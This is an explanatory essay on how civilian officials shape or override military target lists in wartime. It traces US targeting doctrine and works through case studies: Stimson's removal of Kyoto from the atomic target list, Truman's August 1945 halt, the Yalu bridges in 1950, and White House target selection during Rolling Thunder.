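# Civilian control over military target selection in wartime, and whether it works

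## What is a target list, and where can a civilian official change it?

Civilian control over target selection means that civilians in government decide or limit what their armed forces may attack during a war. It is narrower than civilian control of the military in general, which also covers budgets, appointments and the decision to fight. Since the Second World War, presidents, prime ministers and defence ministers have removed targets from military lists, insisted on approving targets one at a time, put whole areas or types of building off limits, and left the choice to commanders under written conditions.

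A civilian official is a head of government, a minister, a defence secretary or a member of their non-military staff. The word "civilians" on its own refers to the people at risk from the strikes.

The fullest public account of how a military draws up a target list is *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's targeting manual for the armed forces, which predates a 2026 change in American targeting doctrine. The manual defines a target as anything that performs a function for the enemy and that a commander is considering for action. A target can be a building, a person, a piece of equipment, an organisation or something that exists only on a network.

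### From nomination to strike

The work that leads to a strike, for example on a fuel depot on the edge of a city, falls into six phases, though staffs often run several at once.

The first phase begins with guidance from the president and the defence secretary, which shapes the objectives of the joint force commander, the officer in charge of all the services' forces in an operation. One objective might be to immobilise the enemy's tanks within two weeks. The commander also sets priorities and decides who may approve the final list. Civilian officials probably have more influence in this phase than at any later point, even though they do not see individual targets, such as a depot, during it.

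The depot is probably already in the regional command's database. In the second phase, analysts treat fuel as a system of wells, refineries, pipelines and stores. They ask how soon losing this depot would affect the tanks, how much fuel the enemy holds elsewhere, and how quickly repair crews could rebuild. If the answers favor an attack, military or intelligence staff make a target nomination, which is a proposal to add an object or person to the list of things to attack. The depot gets an electronic folder. Once analysts have filled it in to a set standard, the depot goes on a list of candidates.

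Intelligence agencies may then vet the depot, which means checking that it is what its folder describes. Vetting is optional, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against vetting every target because the agencies lack the capacity. An agency's doubts do not bind the commander. A board inside the joint force then validates the target by confirming that a strike would serve the commander's aims and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders on when and how forces may fight. *Target Development*, the Federation of American Scientists' summary of the American standards, treats the same two conditions as the core of what makes a target valid.

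The staff must also check the depot and its surroundings against the no-strike list, which holds places that law or policy protects from attack. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), the core of the list is embassies, religious and cultural sites, hospitals, schools, refugee camps, prisons, dams and a few similar places. The regional commander approves the list, the Defense Intelligence Agency verifies the entries, and the command must arrange to update it at least once a year. The commander may move a place from the no-strike list to a target list if it loses its protection, as a hospital can when the enemy stores weapons there and ignores a warning.

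A command may also generate its no-strike list automatically from category codes in the database. Once the responsible officer has approved the codes and the automated process, the list counts as approved, so by 2009 an officer could already approve a list without reading every entry.

The restricted target list contains valid military targets that forces may attack only under stated conditions or with higher approval. For example, forces might be barred from using cluster munitions or required to consult a particular agency first. If the army hoped to use the depot's pipeline after the war, the depot would belong on this list.

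A place may be on the no-strike list for legal reasons or only as a matter of policy. In NATO, the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's political body, designates no-strike entities. In a reservation to *AJP-3.9* (2016), NATO's targeting doctrine, Germany stated that attacking a listed place does not always break the law, since policy alone may have put it on the list. Ministers can lift a policy-based protection by changing the policy, but legal protection ends only when the facts on the ground change.

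The second phase ends when the air, land and naval commanders, among others, nominate validated targets for attack in a given period, and staff, usually in the air component, compile these into a draft list in order of priority. In the third phase, specialists called weaponeers choose a weapon for the depot, and planners produce a casualty estimate, a forecast of how many civilians the strike will kill or injure. The 2009 American method has five levels. At the early levels, the analyst compares the weapon's hazard radius, which comes from tests and computer models, with the distance to the nearest protected building. If the radius is no larger than the distance, the risk is "low" and the analysis stops. Otherwise the analyst moves up a level and tries a smaller bomb, a fuze that lets the bomb bury itself before it explodes, or a particular direction of attack. To use invented figures, if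 blocks of flats stand 120 metres from the depot's tanks, a bomb with a radius of 200 metres fails and one with a radius of 90 metres passes.

Planners use population figures to estimate the number of casualties only at level five, so a target that passes at an earlier level has no casualty estimate. At the first three levels, the risk counts as "low" if a person standing in the open has less than a 10 per cent chance of being seriously or fatally wounded. The method also leaves out weapon malfunctions, crew errors, and passers-by whose presence nobody could have predicted. The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge this and tell commanders not to treat the results as "ground truth". A minister who sees only the result may not know about any of these limits.

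In phase four, planners assign aircraft and other forces to the targets on the draft list. Military lawyers advise the joint force commander, who approves, rejects or amends the list. Units then receive their orders. In phase five, crews plan the mission, confirm that the depot still matches the description in the folder, and attack. In phase six, analysts assess the damage, the weapon's performance and the harm to civilians, and recommend whether to strike again.

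Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) gives a shorter account of the same process, taken from the journalist Shashank Joshi. It has six steps and names a commander, intelligence staff, a weaponeer, a lawyer, planners and operations staff, but no civilian official. The omission seems about right for an ordinary target. Officials normally see the guidance at the start, exceptional targets partway through and, if they ask, the results.

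### Targets that appear during operations

The depot is a planned target because staff knew about it, built a folder and scheduled an attack. Dynamic targeting covers targets that come up during current operations, usually within the present 24 hours. These may be known targets that were not scheduled for that day or targets that nobody expected. For example, a convoy of tanker lorries might leave the depot at dusk. Operations staff and crews find the convoy, fix its position, track it, choose a means of attack, engage and assess. The same legal and intelligence standards apply, but the folder is thinner. A single aircraft that carries both a camera and a missile can do nearly all of these steps, with much less coordination and a much shorter approval.

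A minister would struggle to take part in the decision to strike a convoy that may stay in view for only a few minutes. In that time, someone would have to reach the minister, explain the case and supply legal advice. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise commanders to make as many decisions as possible in advance, and that advice applies even more to ministers. They influence the choice of such targets almost entirely through rules they wrote beforehand.

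A high volume of strikes has a similar effect. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), from the London defence institute RUSI, cites reports of nearly 900 strikes in the first 12 hours of the American and Israeli attack on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, or about one every 48 seconds. An official who gave each strike five minutes would need about 75 hours. Officials could have reviewed the targets beforehand, since the operation drew on decades of collected data and there was time to go through a list before the first day. But case-by-case review on the day itself is very implausible.

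### Five ways to intervene

An override is a civilian official's decision to remove, delay or forbid a target the military wants to attack. It is the best-known form of intervention, but officials have five main tools, some of which work without anyone rejecting a particular strike.

1. Strike off a named target. In 1945 Henry Stimson, the US secretary of war, took Kyoto off the list for the atomic bomb.
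2. Approve every target. President Barack Obama approved each target for certain US drone strikes, though not each strike, according to a military slide in The Intercept's *The Kill Chain*.
3. Exclude areas or categories. The US president or defence secretary may change which kinds of place count as protected in a given operation.
4. Set an approval threshold, a level of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs the approval of someone more senior. A defence secretary might require commanders to refer any strike with an estimate above ten deaths (an invented figure).
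5. Delegate and demand reports. In 2003 a British official recommended that the defence secretary let a commander clear attacks on certain individuals, provided that the minister heard of each one as soon as possible.

Delegation means giving a lower level the power to approve targets, with or without a duty to report back. In practice governments combine these tools, and setting a threshold nearly always also delegates approval of everything below it.

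Each way an official can change a target list has a different weakness. If the official removes a named target, planners may substitute another and the attack still goes ahead. They aren't necessarily being underhand, since the Joint Chiefs of Staff warn commanders that losing one seemingly isolated target can make a whole list ineffective and require a different set of targets for the same effect. Approving every target lets the official see the replacements too, but few ministers can spare the hours for long. Exclusions and thresholds take almost none of the official's time during the fighting and cover moving targets such as convoys as well as fixed ones such as depots, but they depend on the accuracy of the database entry or casualty estimate to which an officer applies them. Delegation with reports depends on somebody reading the reports and being willing to take the power back.

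### Sensitive targets in Washington and London

Under American doctrine, a target is sensitive if it warrants review and approval by the defence secretary or the president. The grounds include a high probability of harm to civilians, diplomatic trouble (over a site near a neighbouring state's border, for example), environmental damage and a bad public reaction. When the expected harm exceeds the criteria for the theatre, the command refers the target upwards through a procedure called sensitive target approval and review.

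The term is easy to confuse with "time-sensitive", which describes a target that forces must hit quickly. A target can be both, and the manual's example is a ballistic missile site with a casualty estimate above the permitted level. This is the worst case for civilian control because the people with authority to approve the strike are also the furthest from it.

The president and the defence secretary issue the guidance that sets casualty thresholds and decision authorities, but regional commanders normally write the criteria for what counts as a sensitive target into their plans and orders. A defence secretary who does not read those criteria closely lets the military decide which questions reach the secretary. Outsiders cannot tell how often this happens. A list of directives from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2017) shows the instruction on sensitive-target review as secret and restricted.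 ALSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), the manual for targets that appear during operations, also has restricted distribution. Published doctrine therefore sets out the lines of authority but not how referrals work in detail, and it does not record how long a secretary takes to decide or how often the secretary refuses.

Counter-terrorism strikes away from conventional battlefields have gone through a different approval process. The Intercept's *White House Finally Releases Its Playbook for Killing and Capturing Terror Suspects* (2016) describes plans that went to agency lawyers and a legal adviser at the National Security Council, then to committees of senior officials from the State, Defense, Justice and Homeland Security departments, the CIA and the military, and finally to the president. A *Presidential Policy Memorandum* on such operations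 sets out a similar process for "country plans", and any change to a plan must go through that process again. The military's target-development standards do not apply to lethal operations by the CIA.

In the United Kingdom the chain is shorter. According to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD Appraisal report 2020* (2020), the Chief of the Defence Staff, the country's most senior officer, commands operations as the prime minister directs, and the defence secretary is responsible for defence policy. The best public evidence on targets concerns the 2003 invasion of Iraq. *Military planning for the invasion, January to March 2003*, a section of the Iraq Inquiry's report, records advice to Geoff Hoon, then defence secretary, on how much of his authority to delegate to Air Marshal Brian Burridge, the British commander in the region. The advice depended on which of two categories an individual fell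 into and where the attack would take place.

| Person under attack | In a military location | In a non-military location |
|---|---|---|
| Category A | up to "high" expected civilian casualties | up to "medium" |
| Category B | up to "medium" | up to "low" |

Each cell gives the level that Burridge could have cleared without asking. Hoon was to hear of every such attack, beforehand if at all possible. Lord Goldsmith, the attorney general, saw no legal objection in principle to delegation if its scope was clearly defined, the commander had proper legal and technical advice, and the public record, especially in Parliament, matched what really happened. He thought it unwise to delegate decisions on targets that raised significant legal issues.

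On paper, an American commander has the authority to strike and refers only exceptional targets upward, while a British commander in 2003 could approve only the kinds of target the minister had delegated to him. If the rules are well drafted, the same cases reach the politician under either system. When the rules don't cover a target, the decision stays with the commander in the American system and goes to the minister in the British one. British practice may have been less strict under the pressure of an air campaign, and the scheme was not tight, since it allowed a commander to accept "high" casualties on his own authority.

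### Four tests of effectiveness

People who claim that an intervention worked, or that it failed, often have different results in mind. There are at least four.

Whether the armed forces obeyed the order is usually the easiest of the four questions to answer, because there are records of orders and strikes. But officers can also follow the letter of an order while working around its substance, and theories of civil-military relations try to explain when they do.

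Judging whether removing a target reduced civilian harm requires a comparison with what would have happened if it had stayed on the list, which nobody can observe. Counting the deaths avoided at the removed target overstates the benefit if planners substituted another target.

One measure of an intervention's success is whether it served its political aim. Officials intervene to keep an ally, avoid a wider war, protect a future peace or calm opinion at home, and sometimes they never write the aim down. An intervention can succeed by this measure without protecting anyone.

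Restrictions on weapons and directions of attack that reduce the danger to civilians also tend to increase the danger to aircrews and the risk that the mission fails. The American casualty method treats these three risks as a trade-off. Civilian control can also harm a military operation by delaying strikes or leaving an enemy capability intact.

In the depot example, a company from a neighbouring country owns half the site, and the air force flies through that country's airspace. The minister removes the depot from the list to keep the airspace open. The air force obeys, but the commander still has orders to stop the tanks within two weeks, so planners substitute three smaller fuel stores inside the city. The estimated number of deaths rises from two for the depot to nine for the three stores together. The neighbour keeps its airspace open, but the air force needs two more nights and a dozen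 extra flights over a defended city.

The minister's order passes the obedience and political tests, but it fails the civilian harm test because it is expected to cause seven more civilian deaths. It also does moderate harm to the military effort. If the planners had found no substitute, the strike records would show two lives spared, but not anyone the tanks killed the following week.

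## How did Stimson keep Kyoto off the atomic target list?

In the summer of 1945 Henry Stimson, the US secretary of war, removed Kyoto from the very short list of targets for the atomic bomb. Enough papers survive to trace his decision almost day by day. Stimson was 77 and had already served as secretary of state. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the secret programme to build the bomb, reported to him.

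### How Kyoto came to head the list

Officers and scientists from the project and the air force formed a Target Committee, which first met on 27 April 1945. They looked for large urban areas between Tokyo and Nagasaki that were at least three miles across, had high strategic value and were still standing. *Four Days in May* (Malloy, 2009) explains that Tokyo scored badly because American bombers had already burned most of it. A bomb that worked mainly by blast would have had few buildings left to knock down there.

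The committee met again on 10 and 11 May in the office of Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Target Committee Recommendations* reproduces the section of the minutes on targets. One member, Dr Stearns, had looked for places in a large urban area that a blast would damage badly and that would probably still be undamaged in August. He proposed five: Kyoto and Hiroshima, both graded AA, the top grade; Yokohama and the Kokura arsenal, both graded A; and Niigata, graded B. The committee recommended the first four, in that order.

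Kyoto had about a million people, and industries were moving there as other cities were destroyed. It was also an intellectual centre, so the Target Committee's members expected its people to be "more apt to appreciate the significance" of the weapon. At the same meetings, they ruled out any small, strictly military target unless it lay within a larger area the blast could damage, because they feared wasting the bomb if it missed.

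In early discussions, planners in Washington assumed the target would be military. *'The Rules of Civilized Warfare'* (Malloy, 2007) traces the switch to cities to Los Alamos in 1943 and 1944, where it followed largely from technical worries about delivering the bomb and making it work. By the time a civilian official saw the names of any proposed targets, engineers and middle-ranking officers had mostly decided what kind of place would be on the list.

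On 15 May a directive asked the Army Air Forces to put Kyoto, Hiroshima and Niigata on a list of "reserved areas". This worked like a no-strike list, except that its purpose was to keep the cities intact for the atomic bomb. Yokohama was never on the list, and bombers burned it on 29 May. Kokura was added on 27 June.

At its third meeting, on 28 May, the committee confirmed Kyoto, Hiroshima and Niigata as the targets. The members also agreed to aim for the city centre and ignore the industrial areas, which were small and scattered around the edges.

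### The refusals

Groves meant to take these choices to General George Marshall, the army chief of staff, but on the morning of 30 May Stimson sent for Groves and asked to see them. Groves tried to put him off, saying he wanted to discuss the report with Marshall first. By Groves's account, Stimson answered that on this matter he was "the kingpin", and waited while Groves's staff fetched the report from across the river. Stimson then called Marshall in from the next office and told him he didn't like the report. Groves later complained that Stimson had double-crossed him.

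Groves told this story years afterwards and had a reputation to protect, so the dialogue deserves some doubt. We can be surer of the outcome because Groves reported it to the air staff straight after the meeting, in a note that Malloy quotes. He wrote that Stimson and Marshall "did not approve the three targets we had selected, particularly Kyoto".

Two days later Stimson told General Henry Arnold, the head of the Army Air Forces, that Kyoto was the one city his bombers must not touch without Stimson's permission. Without this order, ordinary bombers could have burned Kyoto like the other cities, because the air force no longer had a reason to leave it intact once it was off the atomic list.

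Groves kept trying to change Stimson's mind, and on 2 July someone was still compiling a data sheet on Kyoto as a target. Later that month Stimson was in Potsdam, Germany, where the American, British and Soviet leaders were meeting. His assistant George Harrison cabled him there that all the military advisers preparing the attack "definitely favor your pet city", Kyoto, and wanted to be free to use it as their first choice if the crew picked it on the day (*The Acting Chairman of the Interim Committee (Harrison) to the Secretary*).

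Stimson raised Kyoto with President Harry Truman on 24 July. He wrote in his diary that he "again" gave his reasons and that Truman "again" agreed, so the two men had evidently settled the matter before. Groves drafted the written order to strike during the same few days. According to Burr's *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (2005), the senior air commanders apparently did not want sole responsibility for using the weapon on cities and asked for formal authority. Marshall and Stimson approved the draft from Potsdam, and General Thomas Handy, standing in for Marshall in Washington, signed it on 25 July. It named Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata and a new target, Nagasaki.

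Stimson's override held in large part because the target list was short. He could learn about each city and remember it, which no minister can do with several hundred fuel depots and rail yards. He also told Groves, who would have to obey, that the final decision was his, and then rejected the targets in front of Marshall, Groves's superior. After that he had to keep refusing. Given the July cable, a single refusal in May probably would not have lasted until August. Truman's support mattered most at the end, because only the president could have overruled Stimson.

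Stimson's refusal was also easier to sustain because it disrupted the planners' work very little. Hiroshima had the same AA grade as Kyoto, so Groves could continue the operation without his favourite target. Stimson might have met much stiffer resistance if Kyoto had been the only city that met the criteria.

### Why Kyoto?

Stimson gave several reasons at different times, to people he was trying to persuade, and historians have not agreed on which one moved him.

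Of Stimson's possible reasons for sparing Kyoto, concern for post-war relations with Japan has the most direct evidence. In his diary entry for 24 July, he wrote that destroying the city might cause such bitterness that the Japanese would side with the Russians after the war. Joseph Cronin's *Henry L. Stimson and His Visits to Kyoto in 1926 and 1929*, published by Writers in Kyoto, ranks this reason first because Truman would not have agreed for any other. That seems too strong, since it concerns what persuaded Truman rather than what motivated Stimson, and Truman's diary entry the next day doesn't mention Russia in the part on sparing Kyoto. Stimson's entry also dates from eight weeks after he first refused to approve the city as a target, during a conference where the Soviet Union was a major concern. He may have held this view all along, or he may have chosen the argument because it suited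 that week.

Stimson's concern for America's moral standing appears earlier and more often. On 16 May he told Truman that the American reputation for "fair play and humanitarianism" was the world's biggest asset for peace in the coming decades. On 6 June he said that he did not want the United States to get a name for "outdoing Hitler in atrocities". Both remarks come from documents written at the time, so the evidence that he cared is very good. But he was talking about the bombing of cities in general, which explains why he disliked the whole target list but not why he singled out Kyoto. Cronin suspects that guilt over the firebombing played a part, which is plausible, though Stimson never wrote it down.

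Kyoto's history and art explain why Stimson spared it rather than another city. He named them in his 1947 article defending the use of the bomb, and Groves and the physicist Arthur Compton remembered him making the same case. McGeorge Bundy, who helped him write the article, recalled him saying that he needed no instruction on the subject from anyone. These are all later recollections, but they agree and come from people with different interests. A well-known story in which Stimson asks his deputy John McCloy whether he would seem "a sentimental old man" is much weaker evidence, because McCloy told it to a college president, who told it to the interpreter who wrote it down.

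Stimson visited Kyoto in the 1920s, but the popular explanation that he spared the city because he had honeymooned there is wrong. Cronin found that he stayed there in 1929 only because a storm had delayed his ship. He arrived at six in the evening and caught a train at 8.15 the next morning. The visits show that he knew what Kyoto was, but there is little evidence that they influenced his decision beyond that.

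Most likely, Stimson objected to destroying cities, could not stop it, and used what he knew of Kyoto's culture to choose it as the one city he would insist on sparing.

### What the override did not change

Stimson rejected all three cities on 30 May, but two of them later returned to the target list. On 31 May he chaired the Interim Committee, a group of officials and scientists who advised on the bomb. He told them that the attack could not concentrate on a civilian area. But he also accepted that the bomb should make a deep impression on as many people as possible, and the group settled on a vital war plant that employed many workers and was closely surrounded by their houses. Malloy thinks Stimson probably saw this, together with the removal of Kyoto, as a regrettable but acceptable compromise.

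The compromise did not bind the people who planned the attack. Three days earlier the Target Committee had decided to aim at city centres and ignore the factories, and Groves, who was in the room, apparently let Stimson go on believing otherwise. Crews on Tinian later chose aiming points to do the most damage to the city as a whole. Stimson could check that a city was off the list by reading the four names on it, but nobody had to show him that the aiming point matched the target description he had approved.

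Stimson had even less effect on the firebombing. Robert Lovett, his assistant secretary for air, had promised him there would be only precision bombing in Japan, but Stimson then read in the newspapers about a raid on Tokyo. When he asked Arnold about it on 1 June, Arnold said that Japanese industry was spread among workers' houses and that the air force was limiting the damage as much as it could, and Stimson did not press him. On 6 June Stimson complained to Truman about the bombing of cities, but in the same conversation he worried that the air force would leave nothing standing to give the new weapon "a fair background to show its strength". Truman laughed and said he understood.

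Removing Kyoto also opened a place on the list, which Nagasaki filled in the last days before the order. On 9 August the crew set out for Kokura, but various problems ruled that city out, so they went on to Nagasaki. The bomb killed at least 35,000 people immediately.

The order of 25 July allowed the first attack any time after about 3 August and directed the air force to drop further bombs on the listed cities "as soon as made ready by the project staff", without further approval. Truman never signed it, or any other order to use the bomb. Two historians whom Burr cites, Barton Bernstein and Martin Sherwin, have argued that Nagasaki might have been spared if leaders in Washington had kept tight control of delivery, since Hiroshima and the Soviet declaration of war would have been enough to bring surrender. Robert Maddox, however, thinks the second bomb was needed because hardliners in Tokyo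 could otherwise have explained away the first. The order did not provide for any civilian official to consider that question between the two bombings.

### What did Truman think he had approved?

Truman later described the bombing as a terrible decision he had made at Potsdam. The National Security Archive (2017), which publishes declassified American records, considers that he claimed more responsibility than the evidence supports. He mostly let existing plans go ahead, and the targeting decision he took part in was about Kyoto.

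Wellerstein (2025) argues in *The Most Awful Responsibility* that Truman misunderstood the choice between Kyoto and Hiroshima. To save Kyoto, Stimson stressed how civilian it was and how military Hiroshima was by comparison. On this account, Truman came away believing that he had chosen between a city and a military base. Hiroshima did have an important army depot, but it was still a city, and perhaps nine in ten of the dead were civilians.

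The main evidence is Truman's journal for 25 July. He wrote that he had told Stimson to use the bomb against military objectives, soldiers and sailors, "and not women and children". He added that they could not drop it on the old capital, Kyoto, or the new one, Tokyo, and that "the target will be a purely military one". Wellerstein compares this with Stimson's diary for the day before, where Stimson gave long-term strategy towards Japan and Russia as the reason for sparing Kyoto. Each man thought the other agreed with him, but they seem to have had different understandings of what they had agreed to.

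In his briefing notes, Stimson never mentions telling Truman that civilians would die, and a sample announcement that officials gave Truman named "Nagasaki Naval Base" as the target, according to Publishers Weekly's review of *The Most Awful Responsibility*. Early drafts of Truman's radio address of 9 August described Hiroshima as "purely a military base". Stimson then showed him photographs of the damage on 8 August, and the version Truman delivered the next day omitted the word "purely".

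Most scholars read the journal differently, as Wellerstein acknowledges. Bernstein and Richard Frank, among others, have argued that Truman either did not grasp the power of the weapon or deceived himself about the targets. He could have written the same words if he knew that Hiroshima was a city but expected the bomb to wreck mainly the depot, or if he was trying to make himself feel better. The radio address is weaker evidence than the journal, because officials were working hard that week to present the targets as military. Malloy found a memo, also dated 9 August, in which the government's information office asked that all public statements do this.

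The meeting of 6 June is also a problem for Wellerstein's account. Stimson was there to present the Interim Committee's recommendations, which included the workers' houses, and his remark about a "fair background" makes little sense if the target is an isolated base. But Truman had been president for eight weeks, disliked reading long papers, and could have registered only the words "war plant". In Next Big Idea Club's *What You May Not Know About Truman*, Wellerstein claims only that his account is "more likely than not".

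Sparing Kyoto as a civilian city made the other targets sound military. Truman's journal is good evidence that he believed, or wanted to believe, that the target was military, but much weaker evidence that the argument over Kyoto gave him that idea. In any case, he backed Stimson's override without a correct picture of the remaining targets.

### The order of 10 August

The day after the Nagasaki bombing, Groves wrote to Marshall that the next bomb was ahead of schedule and that the air force could use it within about a week. Marshall replied by hand at the foot of the memo that the bomb was "not to be released over Japan without express authority from the President". That afternoon Truman told his cabinet that he had ordered a stop to the atomic bombing. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, wrote in his diary that Truman found the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people too horrible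 and disliked killing "all those kids". When Marshall saw the memo is uncertain, so the exact order of events that day is unclear.

The second bomb may have surprised Truman. The telegram he saw at Potsdam on 24 July gave dates of around 6 August for one bomb "of tested type" and around 24 August for the next. It left out the untested uranium bomb, which was ready at nearly the same time and destroyed Hiroshima. Someone who missed the distinction would have expected more than two weeks between attacks, but the second came three days after the first. Ross, in *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility*, calls the order Truman's first full recognition of what he had authorised.

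Stimson's override had removed one target but left the July order in force, and under that order bombs would keep falling unless somebody intervened. Truman took back the authority it had delegated and required his approval for every use. He did not need to know which cities were on the list or where the crews would aim, and the planners could not get around this by proposing another city, because the rule covered all of them. Approving each use was practical when a new bomb arrived every week or two. Later presidents kept the authority over release, even when they lost track of the targets in their own war plans.

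### How the two decisions score

Stimson's override passes the test of obedience, since no atomic bomb fell on Kyoto, but only because he kept refusing to approve the city as a target. Whether it reduced civilian harm is much harder to judge. If Kyoto had stayed on the list, it would probably have been the first city hit, as Groves later said, and Hiroshima might well have been the second. In that case, the override exchanged Kyoto for Nagasaki. Kyoto was larger, flammable and, as Stimson pointed out, shaped like a cup that would concentrate the blast. More people would probably have died there than in Nagasaki, so the override may have saved lives overall. This is a guess, though, and the number saved would be far below Kyoto's population of a million.

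Stimson's decision to spare Kyoto worked fairly well politically. Japan became an American ally, and Cronin thinks that goodwill over Kyoto made the occupation a little easier, although many Japanese credited an American art historian, Langdon Warner, with saving the city. Nobody can separate the effect of that goodwill from everything else that shaped the occupation. Stimson was less successful in his wider aim of protecting his country's moral reputation, since the bombs fell on two other cities. Sparing Kyoto sacrificed little military advantage. The city had war industries, including a new aircraft-engine factory, but the committee had already decided to ignore factories when it chose where to aim.

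The armed forces obeyed Truman's order too, over a much shorter period. Groves was still pushing to have the next bomb ready, and he was one of several generals who wanted more pressure for using it. On 14 August the emperor decided to accept the Allied terms, at about the time the bomb would have become usable, so the order probably saved few lives or none. Had Japan fought on, the order could have saved tens of thousands of lives, and no other city would have been bombed instead. The order achieved Truman's political aim of keeping the decision for himself, and it did no visible harm to the war effort because the war ended within days. It did not apply to ordinary bombs, which had burned most of Tokyo.

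## Did White House control of targets doom the bombing of North Vietnam?

From March 1965 to October 1968 the United States bombed North Vietnam in a campaign called Rolling Thunder. It aimed to slow the flow of men and supplies to the war in South Vietnam, raise morale there, and punish the North's leaders for continuing the war. President Lyndon Johnson and a few advisers chose the most important targets themselves, and airmen have long blamed them for the campaign's failure. The advisers were cautious partly because they feared that China would join the war, as it had in Korea fifteen years earlier.

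### The Yalu bridges

In November 1950 General Douglas MacArthur's American and allied forces were advancing through North Korea towards the Yalu, the river on the Chinese border. Some 80,000 Chinese troops had already crossed it into Korea, although American intelligence had counted far fewer. On 5 November MacArthur ordered his airmen to destroy the Korean ends of the bridges across the Yalu.

He told Washington the next day in a routine teleconference with the army staff. According to *The Chinese Take a Hand*, a chapter of the Korean War history *Policy and Direction*, the mission might have been well under way before the country's leaders heard of it. But the theatre's air commander, General George Stratemeyer, also sent a message that reached air force officials in Washington about three and a half hours before the planned take-off. Robert Lovett, the deputy defence secretary, who had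 been Stimson's assistant secretary for air in 1945, doubted that cutting the bridges was worth the danger of bombing Chinese territory. Dean Rusk, then an assistant secretary of state, pointed out that the United States had promised to consult the British first and that the Soviet Union had a treaty with China. President Truman said he would approve the attack only if MacArthur's troops faced an immediate and serious threat. The order to postpone all bombing within five miles of the border went out 80 minutes before the bombers were due to leave.

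MacArthur protested that every hour of delay would add to American and allied casualties, and he asked that Truman see the message personally. His change of tone surprised everyone, because two days earlier he had advised Washington against hasty conclusions about the Chinese. Truman gave way because MacArthur was on the scene and felt so strongly. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1950) then allowed attacks on the Korean ends of the bridges, but not on dams or power plants along the river, and told MacArthur to keep out of Chinese airspace. They warned him that China might take the bombing for an attack on its territory and fight harder, perhaps with Soviet help.

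The compromise made the bombing more dangerous. To reach the main bridges without crossing the border, crews had to fly along a single line from a bend in the river, and Chinese gunners placed their batteries beside it. By the end of the month the attacks had cut four of the twelve bridges on Korea's northern rivers, but the Yalu had frozen over in many places and enemy engineers were laying pontoon bridges.

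This was a weaker precedent for Vietnam than it looked. Limits on bombing could not have kept China out of the war in November 1950, because its army was already in Korea. China's public warning that October was about American soldiers crossing the 38th parallel, the line between the two Koreas, not bombing. But several of the people involved had seen how little time there was to stop an attack near China, and Rusk was later secretary of state throughout Rolling Thunder.

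### The 94-target list

The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted a short, heavy campaign against North Vietnam. They picked 94 fixed targets, most in the north-east, and proposed four stages: two weeks on roads and railways in the south of the country, six on the links with China, two on ports and supply dumps, and two on industry outside populated areas. They also wanted to mine the harbour at Haiphong, the main port. Parks explains in *Rolling Thunder and the Law of War* that the Chiefs treated North Vietnam mainly as a route for supplies from abroad. Their list already left out political targets and targets in populated areas. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, sent it to the Pentagon's general counsel, who found it lawful, but McNamara and President Johnson still turned it down.

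Officials chose to start with a few targets in the south of North Vietnam and work gradually northwards. According to *Air War in the North*, part of the secret Defense Department history known as the Pentagon Papers, they apparently accepted the military's view that a gradual campaign would put less pressure on the North. But they thought all-out bombing would carry a much greater risk of a wider war and unacceptable political consequences, and they wanted to be able to offer a halt in return for concessions.

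Air force and navy staffs in the region nominated targets each week. Admiral Sharp, the commander in the Pacific, reviewed the list, and the Joint Chiefs reviewed it again before it went to McNamara. His civilian staff in International Security Affairs then judged each target separately. Military planners had nominated a tyre factory because it made 11,000 tyres a year for the 15,000 trucks on the supply routes, and the North had few spares. The civilian staff noted that the factory made only about 30 tyres a day, fewer than any American manufacturer.

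That office also raised the military's casualty estimates without letting the Joint Chiefs reply. The estimates differed partly because the military counted only civilians near a target, while the office also counted those who worked inside it. The State Department then checked whether any strike would interfere with a peace initiative.

The list finally reached Johnson's Tuesday lunch. The regular guests were the secretaries of state and defence, the national security adviser and the press secretary. Each target had a one-page sheet listing its military value, the risk to aircrews, the casualty estimate and the danger to foreigners. By Parks's account, the guests graded every target on these four points, someone averaged the grades, and Johnson chose the targets. The group also settled details such as the number of aircraft, the route, the weapons and whether crews could return for a second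 attack. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, attended only about three of these lunches a quarter.

Other rules covered whole areas. Attacks within 30 miles of Hanoi, the capital, or 10 miles of Haiphong needed White House approval. Approval was much harder to get in the prohibited areas, which lay within 10 miles of Hanoi and 4 miles of Haiphong. A buffer zone 25 to 30 miles deep ran along the Chinese border. Dams, dikes and fishing boats were off limits everywhere. The prohibited area around Hanoi dates from December 1966, when Johnson's government faced worldwide criticism over raids that had hit civilian areas. The State Department reviewed target lists to keep raids from coinciding with diplomatic efforts, but these raids came just as contacts with North Vietnam through Polish diplomats seemed promising.

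Most flights did not attack targets chosen at the White House lunch. Crews on armed reconnaissance patrolled roads and railways and attacked the trucks, trains and boats they found. Washington set the area, the types of target and the number of flights, but did not pick individual targets. In 1966 American aircraft flew 106,000 sorties over the North, and only about 1,000 of them were against the 22 fixed targets the White House authorised that year.

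### How quickly the targets came off the shelf

In the first weeks, aircraft attacked targets on the Joint Chiefs' list once or twice a week, and by mid-1965 they did so ten or twelve times. But these targets were mostly barracks, depots and bridges in the south of North Vietnam. The chronology in *Air War in the North* shows that the targets the Joint Chiefs valued most were not attacked until much later.

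| Target | First attack |
|---|---|
| Main oil stores at Hanoi and Haiphong | 29 June 1966 |
| Thai Nguyen steelworks | 10 March 1967 |
| Haiphong power plants | 20 April 1967 |
| Two fighter airfields | 24 April 1967 |
| Hanoi power plant | 19 May 1967 |
| Port of Cam Pha | 10 September 1967 |
| Phuc Yen airfield | 25 October 1967 |
| Mining of Haiphong harbour | never during Rolling Thunder |

Johnson's government added sixteen fixed targets on 9 August 1967, six of them inside the Hanoi circle. The same day, a Senate subcommittee opened hearings on the air war, and its report later condemned the government for ignoring military advice. By 19 August the Pacific command had orders to suspend attacks inside the circle again. In November the Joint Chiefs asked for 24 more targets, and McNamara and Rusk agreed on ten. On 31 March 1968 Johnson stopped the bombing of most of the North.

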